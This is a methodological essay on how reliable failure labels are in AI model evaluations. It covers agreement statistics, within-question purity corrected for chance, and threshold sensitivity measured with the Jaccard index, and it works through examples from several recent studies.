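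When reviewers for only six languages had finished, Sonnet 5 found Collapse in 62.1% of the wrong answers and the human reviewers found it in 58.6%, so these early results did not reveal Sonnet 5's large excess of Collapse labels. These were the languages in which the models did best. A sample for checking labels has to include the conditions in which models do badly, since most of the failures occur there.

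### Rules, model judges and revised definitions

In the Beesetty study, people could reproduce a label that the automated labeller could not. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* found a similar but smaller gap when it used fixed rules to sort failures by how a model had mishandled the documents it received. On its 300 failed answers, kappa was 0.588 between the two annotators but 0.355 between the rules and the labels the annotators finally agreed on.

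The rules did worst on "integration", a failure to combine several pieces of evidence. They assigned it 74 times, while the final human labels contained only 16 cases, so at least 58 of the rules' labels were wrong. An overcount of more than fourfold also affects the broad patterns, so it remains a problem even though the study sensibly uses its labels only as a guide to those patterns. The human annotators were not very consistent about this category either, using the label 30 and 18 times before they compared notes.

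In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) sorted outputs into six categories to study how compressing a model changes its reasoning. Two annotators agreed on 93% of 300 outputs, with a kappa of 0.906. Part of this agreement was easy to reach, because two of the categories apply only to correct answers and the other four only to wrong ones, so the answer key already separates the two groups. All 21 disagreements were over whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound or "hollow", meaning that it skipped steps or could not be verified.

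This result supports the definitions, but a language model assigned the labels used for the study's main findings. Oladri and colleagues checked that model by comparing its labels with a second model's on another 600 outputs.

| Category | Outputs | Agreement between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| No Failure | 227 | 90.3% |
| Hollow Convergence | 73 | 82.2% |
| Shortcut Collapse | 155 | 80.6% |
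| Premise Hijacking | 85 | 38.8% |
| Overcounting | 13 | 7.7% |
| Confidence Snowballing | 36 | 0.0% |

The models' overall agreement was 71.3%, but they never agreed on "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise correct steps. The two human annotators had agreed on this category perfectly, so its definition can't be hopelessly vague. The models' disagreement could affect one of the study's headline findings, that compression cut this category from 15.8% of a small model's wrong answers to almost none, while "Shortcut Collapse", which covers skipped steps and unjustified leaps, rose from 44% to 78%. If the second model would have labelled many of the "snowballing" answers as shortcuts before compression, the shift would be smaller under its labels. Oladri and colleagues flag the category as less certain.

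Better definitions may help when people disagree. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, built a scheme of 65 failure types from research papers and from GitHub bug reports and discussions. Agreement in a pilot was only about 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because of ambiguous cases at the boundaries between categories, so they added rules for those cases. For instance, a failure is external if a tool is unavailable, the agent's if the agent sends the tool the wrong arguments, and mixed if the tool returns a malformed reply and the agent fails to check it.

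A second annotator, who had not seen the original labels, later agreed with them on the failure type at 0.65 for 150 GitHub failures and 0.72 for 80 from the literature. These are good figures, because two people choosing among 65 types will seldom match by chance. However, the pilot and the later checks used different samples, and the second annotator had also trained on separate cases, so the new rules may not explain all of the improvement.

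Li and colleagues also report kappas between a person and a language model of 0.72 for the literature and 0.81 for GitHub. The GitHub figure is higher than the one between two people. However, the candidate labels in the main coding included suggestions from a language model, which may have raised the person's agreement with the model. The second annotator never saw these suggestions, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model was the better labeller.

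### What broader categories gain and lose

Merging categories is the other common response to low agreement. Two labellers who gave an item the same label will still match after the merger, so percent agreement can only rise or stay the same. An increase is therefore no evidence by itself that the broader categories are clearer.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, audited practice environments for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each environment combines a task with a program that checks whether the agent has completed it. GPT-5.4 sorted the environments into eight classes, one for clean environments and seven for defects such as a weak checker or a leaked answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 120 of them, 15 from each class, without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. The two models chose the same class for 22.5% of the sample.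 When Yao and colleagues merged the seven defect classes into one, agreement rose to 83.3%.

Much of that rise is due to chance, because seven eighths of the sample now belonged to a single class and the models would have agreed on about 77% of cases by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose only from 0.11 to 0.28. The environments that GPT-5.4 had called clean matter most because they are the candidates for training, and Opus 4.8 confirmed only 6 of those 15. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that share is 20% to 64%.

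Yao and colleagues therefore reasonably treat the audit as a way to discard environments with obvious defects, and they warn that their figures for clean environments may be too optimistic. They also point out that one environment can have several defects, so two judges may both be right when they name different ones. Merging the defects deals with that problem, but developers can then no longer learn from the audit what to repair.

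*Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated witnesses for training lawyers. A lawyer's question invited a cooperative witness to accept personal blame, and Claude Sonnet 5 sorted the replies into five types: full admission, qualified admission, deflection, polite refusal and direct refusal. PABAK between Claude's labels and those of human annotators was 0.311, which corresponds to the same label on 22 of 49 replies. When the researchers merged every type except full admission into one category, agreement rose to 45 of 49 and PABAK to 0.837.

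The merged label fits the study's question of whether the witness would give in completely. But full admissions are rare, and the reported AC1 of 0.911 is possible only if Sonnet 5 and the annotators never put the same reply in that category. In all four disagreements, only one side called the reply a full admission. Positive agreement is therefore zero, and kappa is zero or slightly below.

The published result is that 99% of 300 witnesses kept some self-protection while staying cooperative. The annotators checked 48 replies on that combined criterion and failed six, a pass rate of 87.5%. Sonnet 5 passed all six. Vetticaden and colleagues reread them and concluded that Sonnet 5 had followed the written rule. They may be right, but then the annotators had understood the rule differently, and PABAK was high despite that difference.

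The merger also removed a distinction that a lawyer might want. Sonnet 5 classed 35% of the replies as deflections to a team or process and 31% as direct refusals, and a lawyer would probably need different follow-up questions for each. Vetticaden and colleagues report this breakdown but do not rely on it.

Merging categories can even remove the subject of a study. Oladri and colleagues wanted to measure hollow reasoning behind correct answers. Combining it with sound reasoning would have eliminated all 21 of their annotators' disagreements, but they could no longer have measured how often it occurred. Researchers should choose which categories to merge based on the claim they intend to make, preferably before anyone has seen the agreement figures.

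### One expert or a panel

When experts disagree with each other, no automated labeller can match all of them. In a simple model, "yes" and "no" are equally common, every expert is right with the same probability a, and their errors are independent. The kappa between two experts is then (2a − 1)². A labeller that is always right would have a kappa of only 2a − 1 with each expert, which is the square root of the kappa between two experts. If the kappa between experts is 0.40, a perfect labeller would score 0.63 against any one of them.

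A panel raises this ceiling because its members' mistakes partly cancel. If each expert is right with probability a, the majority of four, with ties settled at random, is right with probability 3a² − 2a³. When the experts' agreement with each other is 0.40, the panel is right about 91% of the time, compared with 82% for each expert alone. A perfect labeller's agreement with that panel would be 0.82.

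*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of this size to study conversations in which two copies of a model each held half of the information needed to solve a puzzle. A language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the pair had kept to stated facts, asked each other for missing ones, combined them and rechecked the result. Four experts answered the same questions for 100 conversations. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. The last column uses the simple model to estimate how well a fifth expert of the same skill would match the panel, which is (3κ − κ²)/2, where κ is the kappa between experts.

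| Question | Experts with each other | Automated judge with the majority | Estimate for a fifth expert with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to stated facts | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Asked for missing facts | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Combined the facts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Rechecked the result | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

On the first three questions, the judge matched the majority better than the experts matched each other. Sun and colleagues cite the result on the first question as support for the automated labels and attribute the gap to the majority vote, which evens out differences in strictness between experts. But a majority is easier to match than an individual, so a fairer test would compare how well the judge and a single expert each match the panel. By the estimates in the table, the judge was better than an expert at spotting invented facts and probably worse at the other three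 tasks. With 100 conversations, each kappa is uncertain by about ±0.15, so only the first and last gaps are large enough to take seriously. The researchers could replace the estimates with measurements by comparing each expert with the majority of the other three.

Relying on one expert also makes the result depend on who that expert is. When experts judged whether the pair had rechecked its result, the kappa between any two of them ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. A labeller that copied one expert perfectly could therefore look poor or fairly good, depending on which other expert supplied the reference labels. At least two experts should label some of the same failures, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a kappa of 0.5 reflects a weak labeller or is about as high as experts reach with each other on that category.

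A majority vote works best when experts make independent mistakes, such as overlooking an invented number in a long transcript. It helps less when they understand the category differently, because the result then depends on which interpretation is more common on the panel. Discussing disagreements, as the annotators did in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, can reveal these differences. The resulting labels may still not be reproducible, since another pair of experts might settle the same cases differently.

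A majority can also outvote the one person who sees the problem. In another part of their study, Vetticaden and colleagues asked three lawyers which of two passages, one real and one simulated, was more plausible as real testimony. Two showed no clear preference for the real one. The third chose it in 45 of 50 cases and called the other five ties. This lawyer had worked on similar simulators and knew what machine-written text tends to look like. The researchers rightly reported the three sets of judgements separately, because pooling them would have hidden that someone with the relevant experience could tell the passages apart.

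## Purity of labels within a question

An expert check compares two labels for the same failed run, but a label such as "stubborn error" also implies something about the model's other failures on that question. Within-question purity tests this implication by comparing the labels of several failed runs on the same question. It needs no expert, but it is easy to misread because purity can be high even when the labels are unrelated to the questions.

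### Two averages, and agreement between pairs of runs

A question's purity is the share of its labelled failures that have the most common label, leaving out successful runs. If the labeller records "invented tool output" for four of five failures and "refusal" for the fifth, purity is 0.8.

Purity can be averaged over questions in two ways. The per-question average gives every question the same weight, so it suits claims about questions. Pooled purity, which suits claims about failures, adds up the count of the most common label in each question and divides by the total number of labelled failures. If a model fails one question ten times, with nine matching labels, and another question twice, with two different labels, the purities are 0.9 and 0.5. The per-question average is 0.70, but pooled purity is 10/12, or 0.83, because most of the failures come from the purer question.

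Purity comes from research on clustering, where a program sorts documents into groups and evaluators check whether each group contains documents of one known class. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a page from the 2008 textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, gives an example with 17 documents in three groups. The most common class makes up 5 of 6 documents in one group, 4 of 6 in another and 3 of 5 in the last, so pooled purity is 12/17, or 0.71. For failure labels, the groups are questions and the classes are labels.

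Pairwise agreement is a stricter measure than purity. It is the chance that two failed runs of the same question, drawn at random, have the same label. Five failures form ten pairs. If four have one label and the fifth has another, six of those pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.6, although purity is 0.8. A label that occurs c times among n failures contributes c(c − 1)/2 matching pairs out of n(n − 1)/2. In the textbook example, 20 of the 40 pairs within groups match.

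Pairwise agreement also takes the less common labels into account. Counts of 3 and 2 give the same purity (0.6) as counts of 3, 1 and 1, but pairwise agreement is 0.4 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators each marked the point where a run by a multi-agent system had failed. All three chose the same point in 396 of 536 cases, and at least two did in 514. The formulas for three runs also apply to three annotators. The result depends on the measure, with an average purity of 0.90, pairwise agreement of 0.81, and a unanimous share of 0.74.

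### How high purity gets by chance

A question with only one labelled failure always has a purity of 1. Stanford NLP warns of the same problem in clustering, where purity is perfect if every document has its own cluster. These questions can't show whether a label recurs, so researchers should exclude them and report how many there were. They may be the majority for a model that seldom fails.

Questions with two or more failures can also have high purity by chance. Suppose a labeller uses three labels with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the label has no link to the question. Two runs then match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A matching pair has purity 1 and any other pair has purity 0.5, so the expected purity is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. For five runs, the same calculation over all possible splits gives 0.66. This is still higher than the 0.6 frequency of the most common label,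 because purity is computed from whichever label is most common on each question.

| Labelled failures per question | Expected purity, label frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Expected purity, label frequencies 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The table shows why raw purity is a poor way to compare models. If a strong model fails each question twice and a weak one fails each question five times, the strong model will appear more consistent even when neither model's labels depend on the question. Expected pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem. For the first set of frequencies, it is 0.46 with any number of runs above one.

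A scheme with one dominant label scores even higher. If 90% of all failures are labelled "reasoning error", purity will be about 0.9 on questions chosen at random, and it would be 1 if the labeller gave every failure that label.

The correction has the same form as kappa:

(observed purity − expected purity) / (1 − expected purity)

With five failures per question, an observed purity of 0.80 under the first set of frequencies is (0.80 − 0.66) / 0.34 = 0.41 when corrected for chance. An observed purity of 0.92 under the second set is only about 0.20 after the same correction, so the second scheme's labels are less strongly linked to the question even though their raw purity is higher.

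In real data, the number of failures usually differs between questions, and shuffling is the easiest way to find the expected value. De Vries, Geva and Trotman (2012), in *Document Clustering Evaluation*, proposed this for clusters. They shuffle the documents into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, score those groups, and subtract that score from the real one. They don't divide by 1 minus the expected value, so the score for perfect purity depends on the data.

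De Vries and colleagues also describe the average make-up of a shuffled group. If three classes contain 10, 20 and 30 documents, on average half of each shuffled group comes from the largest class. Expected purity is higher than one half when groups are small, and is about 0.69 for two documents drawn from this collection.

To apply the method to failure labels, a researcher shuffles the labels at random across all the failures, keeping the number of labelled failures on each question fixed, and recalculates purity. The researcher repeats this several thousand times. The average purity across the shuffles is the expected purity. The share of shuffles with purity at least as high as in the real data is a p-value for the hypothesis that labels have no link to questions. A small p-value doesn't mean purity is high, since with enough questions even a slight link will produce one.

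Researchers should shuffle labels within each model separately. If one model mostly refuses and another mostly miscalculates, mixing their labels lowers the expected purity, so each model looks consistent within questions merely because it differs from the other. To test whether labels follow the question and not just its subject, researchers should also shuffle within subjects, because mathematics questions may all get the label "calculation error" without any one of them having its own characteristic failure.

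### Intervals that resample whole questions

The bootstrap that gives an interval for expert agreement can also give one for purity. It draws whole questions with all their labelled runs. *Repair or Resample?* applies this method to agreement between annotators, using 20,000 resamples of whole cases and keeping each case's three ratings together. Corrected purity also requires recomputing the expected value for each resample. A question drawn twice must count as two questions, because merging the copies would change the number of failures per question.

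Resampling individual runs would give the interval the wrong width and also inflate purity, because a run drawn twice always matches itself. For example, if a question has two failures with different labels, its purity is 0.5. Drawing two runs from it with replacement picks the same run twice half the time, so the average purity of the resamples is 0.75.

### Does low purity mean the labels are bad?

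Low purity means that the same model gets different diagnoses on the same question. Whether this proves the scheme is bad depends on what the label is meant to describe.

A label for a whole question can be unreliable even if every run is labeled correctly. Suppose that, in the long run, 60% of a question's failures are "wrong formula" and 40% are "arithmetic slip." A researcher who labels the question by the majority of five failed runs will choose "arithmetic slip" about 32% of the time.

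If the label describes only the run, the argument also assumes that a model fails each question in one way, and models often don't. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that read images on a task whose answer was a sequence of eight colours, with three runs per model. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 41.7% (Kimi-K3) and 74.3% (GLM-4.6V) of the time. Given how many sequences are possible, this is good evidence that the errors are systematic, as the researchers conclude. But between a quarter and more than half of the paired failures differed, and labellers couldn't have caused the differences because none were involved. Two different wrong sequences might still belong to the same failure type, so a scheme with broad categories could have higher purity than these figures.

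Some tasks consistently produce the same failure. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) had four models attempt 50 coding tasks repeatedly. Llama 4 reliably produced invalid results on 33 of them and GPT-5 on 19. On such tasks, an agent's fixes were far more alike from run to run than on tasks where its failures varied. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models failed reliably, which suggests that something in the task misled them. A question label is reasonable in these cases.

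Some types of failure also recur across runs more often than others. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, covers 3,600 combinations of model and task with three runs each. When a data-science failure occurred, it appeared in all three runs 51.9% of the time. The figure was 35.6% for reasoning failures and 8.3% (10 of 121) for failures of a tool or the running program. A developer can therefore learn very little about the next run from the label for a crashed tool, even if the label is accurate.

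Purity can easily be high even when a failure does not recur. If a tool crashes in one of three runs and the other two succeed, the question has one labelled failure and a purity of 1. Recurrence over all runs, including successful ones, better indicates whether a failure will come back. An evaluator who wants to describe questions should report recurrence alongside purity.

High purity may also arise because the labeller is responding to the question and not to what the model did. This happened with Beesetty's mistranslated problem, where Sonnet 5 gave most of the answers the same label and native speakers seldom agreed with it. One way to check is to have the labeller predict the label from the question without the transcript. If those predictions match the real labels about as often as labels from two runs match each other, the purity is weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

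### Relabelling one transcript, then labelling fresh runs

To tell an inconsistent labeller from a model that fails in several ways, a researcher can label several failed runs of each question, and label each failed transcript at least twice without showing the labeller its earlier label.

Let R be the chance that two labels for the same transcript match, and F the chance that labels for two different failed runs of the same question match. If the runs are interchangeable and the repeat labels are independent, R can't be lower than F in the long run. The disagreement between runs then splits exactly into two parts:

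1 − F = (1 − R) + (R − F)

The labeller's disagreement with itself is 1 − R, and the additional disagreement due to differences between runs is R − F. Suppose R is 0.90 and F is 0.60. Of the 0.40 disagreement between runs, 0.10 comes from the labeller and 0.30 from the runs. If R were 0.62 instead, the labeller would account for nearly all of the disagreement, and the first thing to fix would be the prompt or the labelling model. If expected pairwise agreement is 0.46, an F of 0.60 shows that labels depend somewhat on the question, but not enough to justify one label per question.

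The split uses pairwise agreement because the same split would not be exact for purity. It also measures differences between runs only through the labels assigned to them. A labeller that always calls long transcripts "gave up" would have a high R, and differences in length would then count as differences in how the model fails, so an expert still has to check the labels.

Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used this design for accuracy scores in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*. They collected three fresh sets of answers from each of three AI products to questions about office documents. A panel of three language models then graded each set three times. A product's score had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 between gradings of the same answers. They conclude that extra money is better spent on fresh answers than on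 more grading.

They also based their confidence intervals on the three sets of answers, not the nine gradings. The interval for GPT-5.5 Thinking is ±1.11 points, but treating the nine gradings as independent would have narrowed it to about ±0.32. The ratio between the two kinds of noise may differ for failure labels, because each accuracy score averages thousands of yes-or-no verdicts and a scheme with overlapping categories is harder to apply than an answer key.

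### How often labellers repeat themselves

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes the task closest to failure labelling. Language-model judges read transcripts of coding agents and marked the step where the agent made its first mistake. Each judge did this three times for 20 transcripts from each of two agents. The judges also read ten successful runs by each agent, in which they would ideally have found no mistake.

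| Judge | Same answer three times, first agent | Same answer three times, second agent | Successful runs marked as containing a mistake, first and second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 and 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 8 and 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 and 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 and 3 of 10 |

Consistency varied widely among judges with the same instructions. Part of the inconsistency comes from the form of the answer, since the first agent's runs averaged 61 steps and a judge that moved its mark by one step counted as inconsistent. A scheme with six categories would be easier to repeat. But the more repeatable judges were also the ones that found mistakes in most of the successful runs. Shen and colleagues restarted the first agent from just before and just after the marked steps to see whether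 its chance of success had fallen there, and found no drop at 64 of 95 steps. GPT-6 Astra's 19 out of 20 is therefore evidence that its labels are repeatable, but not that they identify the cause of the failure.

Judges do much better with narrow yes-or-no questions. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 decided three times whether each answer met a given criterion. Pairs of verdicts matched 94.9% of the time, and all three matched in 92.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.87. Agreement fell to 88.9% for criteria that some answers to the prompt met and others didn't. This lower figure is more relevant to failure labels, because the overall average is raised by easy cases in which nearly every answer passes or nearly every answer fails.

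Yazdani and colleagues also looked at fresh answers and found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the model and dataset, received the same verdict for every answer in a group. These figures can't be compared directly with the 92.4%, because they used eight answers per prompt in training, and a larger group is less likely to be unanimous. Agreement of 94.9% between two verdicts implies that a single verdict departs from the judge's usual one about 2.6% of the time. At that rate, eight verdicts on equivalent answers would all match about 81% of the time. The judge's inconsistency could therefore explain the highest observed figure, but in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, no more than 73% of criteria were unanimous, so the answers themselves must have differed.

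Setting a model's temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its output, doesn't guarantee identical labels. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge 100 requests at temperature zero and sent the same requests again at least 24 hours later. Each request asked for a ranking of ten items, and 78 of the rankings were unchanged. Repeats on the same day agreed about as often as repeats on different days (median rates of 80.5% and 80.0%), so the delay doesn't explain the changes. A likely cause is that a shared server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations.

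The 78% figure would be too pessimistic for most failure labels, because a swap of two neighbouring items anywhere in the ranking counted as a mismatch. In the same replays, the top item stayed the same in 95% of cases, and 98.6% of pairs of items kept their order. Choosing one category for a failure is more like naming the top item than reproducing a full ranking. A researcher should therefore measure repeatability on the exact output the study uses. The replays also show little need to wait a day before relabelling.

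Numerical ratings can be much noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between repeated scores for the same question made up 44.7% of the total variance. With a labeller that noisy, we would learn very little about the model under test from low purity.

Even perfect repeatability does not rule out important sources of error. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared ten repeat scorings by each judge with the scores of three different judges, and found that the spread between judges was two to four times the spread within one. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that repeating a fixed prompt captures only the randomness in the model's output, not the effect of the prompt's wording. Measuring that effect requires paraphrased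 instructions, and even three phrasings give an imprecise estimate. The effect can be large, as it was when Beesetty gave Sonnet 5 the human reviewers' instructions. In the formula above, R and F are both defined for one labeller with one prompt, so the split does not show what another reasonable prompt would have produced.

### Is a label a property of the problem or of the model?

Purity can also be measured across models, to test whether a problem gets the same label whichever model attempts it. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* for the robustness of correct answers to competition mathematics problems. They were taking part in a contest whose organisers rewrote each problem in several ways, for example by renaming things or adding a contradictory premise. An answer is "robust" if no kind of rewrite lowers the model's accuracy by more than 0.10,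 and "spurious" if at least one lowers it by 0.25 or more. Cases in between get no label.

In the organisers' data, the labels seemed to be a property of the problem. When two of the four small models had a label for the same problem, the labels matched in all 20 pairs. Pooled purity, the share of all labels that matched the most common label for their problem, was 0.986, which corresponds to 70 of 71 labels.

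Ishraq and colleagues then produced their own set of 507 labels for 96 problems, covering seven configurations: the four small models and a larger one at three levels of reasoning effort. This time the most common label matched only 82.6% of the labels, and 37 problems had the same label in every configuration.

Purity was 0.826, but chance alone would give roughly 0.76, because 370 of the 507 labels were "robust" and each problem had about five labels. Corrected for chance, purity is only about 0.26. Similarly, 39% of problems were unanimous, compared with about 21% expected by chance. The labels depend on the problem, but far too weakly for one label to represent all seven configurations.

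The organisers' data have only 71 labels for 36 problems, and having fewer labels per problem raises purity somewhat. If "robust" were equally common there and every problem had two labels, chance would give a purity of about 0.80, and problems with a single label would push it higher. That accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.826 and 0.986. A more serious limitation is that only 11 problems had labels from more than one model. The models agreed on all 11, but the lower limit of the Wilson interval for 11 out of 11 is 74%. The 36 problems also came from only 29 templates, because some were copies of others with one number changed. Ishraq and colleagues therefore resampled whole templates when they calculated intervals for their predictions, and an interval for purity would need the same resampling.

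The two sets of labels also differ in how they were made. Ishraq and colleagues used five kinds of rewrite, none of them equivalent to the contradictory premises written by experts. Those premises determined the organisers' labels more often than any other kind of rewrite did. A premise that nearly every model overlooks would make the models' labels agree. The labels from Ishraq and colleagues also failed the quality checks the team had set in advance. On 24 cases that both sets covered, kappa was 0.20, with an interval from 0 to 1.

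Ishraq and colleagues acknowledge that these failures could mean that their labels were noisy or that there was little to find. Repeating the whole procedure for the same model and problem, with new rewrites and answers, would help distinguish these explanations. If the repeated labels matched no more often than labels from different models, noise could explain the low purity. If they matched much more often, robustness would depend on the model as well as the problem.

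## Moving the thresholds and measuring the overlap

Many labelling schemes use numerical cut-offs that could reasonably be a little higher or lower. If a scheme calls a question "stubborn" when the model gets it wrong in at least 60% of runs, a reader may want to know how many of those questions would still be stubborn at 65%. Within-question purity can't show this, because it compares labels from a single version of the scheme.

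The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which the botanist Paul Jaccard devised to compare the plants growing in different places. For two sets A and B, it is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a category contains 50 questions before a cut-off moves and 50 afterwards, and 40 questions are in both sets. The two sets contain 60 different questions in total, so the index is 40/60, or 0.67, although the size of the category hasn't changed.

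To apply it, a researcher keeps the transcripts and the scores computed from them fixed, moves one cut-off, and labels everything again. Comparing the old and new members of each category gives one category Jaccard per category. The researcher then does the same in the other direction, for every other cut-off, and for several cut-offs at once. (Item Jaccard uses the same formula to compare the labels that two labellers give to one item.)

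Category Jaccard (J) can be converted to positive agreement by treating the two versions of the scheme as two labellers. Positive agreement is then 2J / (1 + J), so a Jaccard index of 0.80 corresponds to positive agreement of 0.89, and 0.50 corresponds to 0.67. The two measures always rank results in the same order, but the Jaccard index is lower unless the overlap is perfect or zero.

### Categories with a single cut-off

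If a category contains every item that scores at or above a single cut-off, raising the cut-off can only remove items and lowering it can only add them. The smaller set is therefore contained in the larger one, and the index is the smaller count divided by the larger. The index is 0.8 both when a category shrinks from 100 items to 80 (80/100) and when it grows from 100 to 125 (100/125).

This lets readers compute the index from published counts, without the lists of items. When the sets aren't nested, the smaller count divided by the larger still gives an upper limit on the index, because the overlap can't be bigger than the smaller set and the union can't be smaller than the larger one.

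How far the index falls depends on how many items score close to the cut-off. Let S(t) be the share of items that score at least t, and let f(t) be the density at t, meaning the share of items per unit of score. Raising the cut-off by a small step d removes about d × f(t) of the items, so

J = S(t + d) / S(t) ≈ 1 − d × f(t) / S(t)

Lowering the cut-off by the same small step gives the same approximation. If 250 of 1,000 failures score at least 0.60, and 40 of those score below 0.62, the density is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2 and the share beyond the cut-off is 0.25. Raising the cut-off by 0.02 then gives an overlap of 1 − 0.02 × 2 / 0.25 = 0.84, which matches the direct count of 210/250.

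Rare categories are more sensitive to threshold changes because the density of scores at the cut-off is divided by the category's small share of cases. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.52 gives an index of 0.96. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 gives 0.60, because the category loses two fifths of its members.

A category that lies between two cut-offs can lose items at one end and gain them at the other. Suppose 1,000 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a category covers 0.40 to 0.60. Moving both cut-offs up by 0.05 removes 50 items and adds 50 others. The category still has 200 members, but only 150 items are in both versions and 250 are in at least one, so the index is 150/250 = 0.6. The "Read" category in the bug-repair study by Kim and colleagues could change in the same way.

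### Why the share of unchanged labels can mislead

Many researchers report a simpler figure, the share of all items whose label stays the same. This figure has the same weakness as percent agreement for rare categories. If a category shrinks from 20 items to 10 in a set of 1,000, 99% of the labels are unchanged, but the category has lost half its members and its overlap index is 0.5.

The share of unchanged labels sets a lower limit on a category's index. If a fraction u of all labels changed and the category originally held a fraction p of the items, the index is lowest when every changed item left that category, which gives 1 − u/p. With 1% of labels changed, a category that held 40% of the items has an index of at least 0.975, while one that held 2% could have an index as low as 0.5. A study that reports only the share of unchanged labels should therefore also give the category sizes,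 so that readers can calculate this limit.

### Labels from five runs that change in jumps

A training method for small language models shows how the possible values of a score affect a threshold test. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each maths problem five times and labelled the problem by how the attempts failed. A stronger model then wrote corrected solutions for the small model to learn from, with different instructions for each label.

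The scheme uses two numbers. The error rate is the share of the five answers that are wrong. Error consistency is the share of the wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer, so it is a kind of purity computed on answers instead of failure labels.

| Label | Error rate | Error consistency | Instructions to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | At least 0.6 | At least 0.8 | Attack the mistaken approach from several angles |
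| Inconsistent | At least 0.6 | Below 0.8 | Supply a complete, structured method |
| Sporadic | Above 0 but below 0.6 | Not used | Change as little as possible |

With five runs, the error rate of a failed problem can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so any error cut-off above 0.4 and up to 0.6 means "at least three wrong answers" and produces the same labels. Likewise, with any consistency cut-off above 0.75 and up to 0.8, a problem counts as stubborn if all its wrong answers match, or if four out of five do.

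Zhu and colleagues tested other cut-offs on the 63,062 problems that the small model got wrong at least once, keeping the five answers to each problem fixed. They reported the share of labels that matched the originals.

| Error cut-off | Consistency cut-off | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0 | 95.1% to 97.9% |
| 0.4 | All values tested | 67.6% to 77.8% |
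| 0.7 or 0.8 | All values tested | 80.0% to 85.5% |

They conclude that the small number of runs gives the method a "natural robustness" to the choice of threshold. But the perfect score in the first row comes from coarse counting, and would have been 100% for any model and any set of problems. The six settings in the second row amount to only two rules. Error cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 are equivalent, and so are consistency cut-offs of 0.9 and 1.0, because no problem can have a consistency between 0.8 and 1.

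The labels are also robust in only one direction, because both cut-offs are at the top of the range in which nothing changes. The error cut-off can fall from 0.6 to 0.41 without changing any label, but raising it to 0.61 relabels every problem with three wrong answers as sporadic. The best reported result at an error cut-off of 0.7 or 0.8 is 85.5%. It must come from leaving the consistency cut-off at 0.8, since moving that too can only change more labels. So 14.5% of the problems, or about 9,100, had exactly three wrong answers. By the same reasoning, 22.2% had exactly two.

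These shares also set an upper limit on the category Jaccard, which Zhu and colleagues did not report. At an error cut-off of 0.4, the sporadic category keeps only the problems with one wrong answer. Since 36.7% of the problems had two or three wrong answers, at most 63.3% had one. The category would therefore keep at most 63.3 of every 85.5 problems, so its Jaccard index would be at most 0.74.

Changing the consistency cut-off only moves problems between "stubborn" and "inconsistent". One of the two alternative rules changed 4.9% of all labels, so one of these categories lost about 3,100 problems to the other. With the same 95.1% of labels unchanged, the index for the category that lost problems would be 0.88 if it had held 40% of all problems and 0.51 if it had held 10%.

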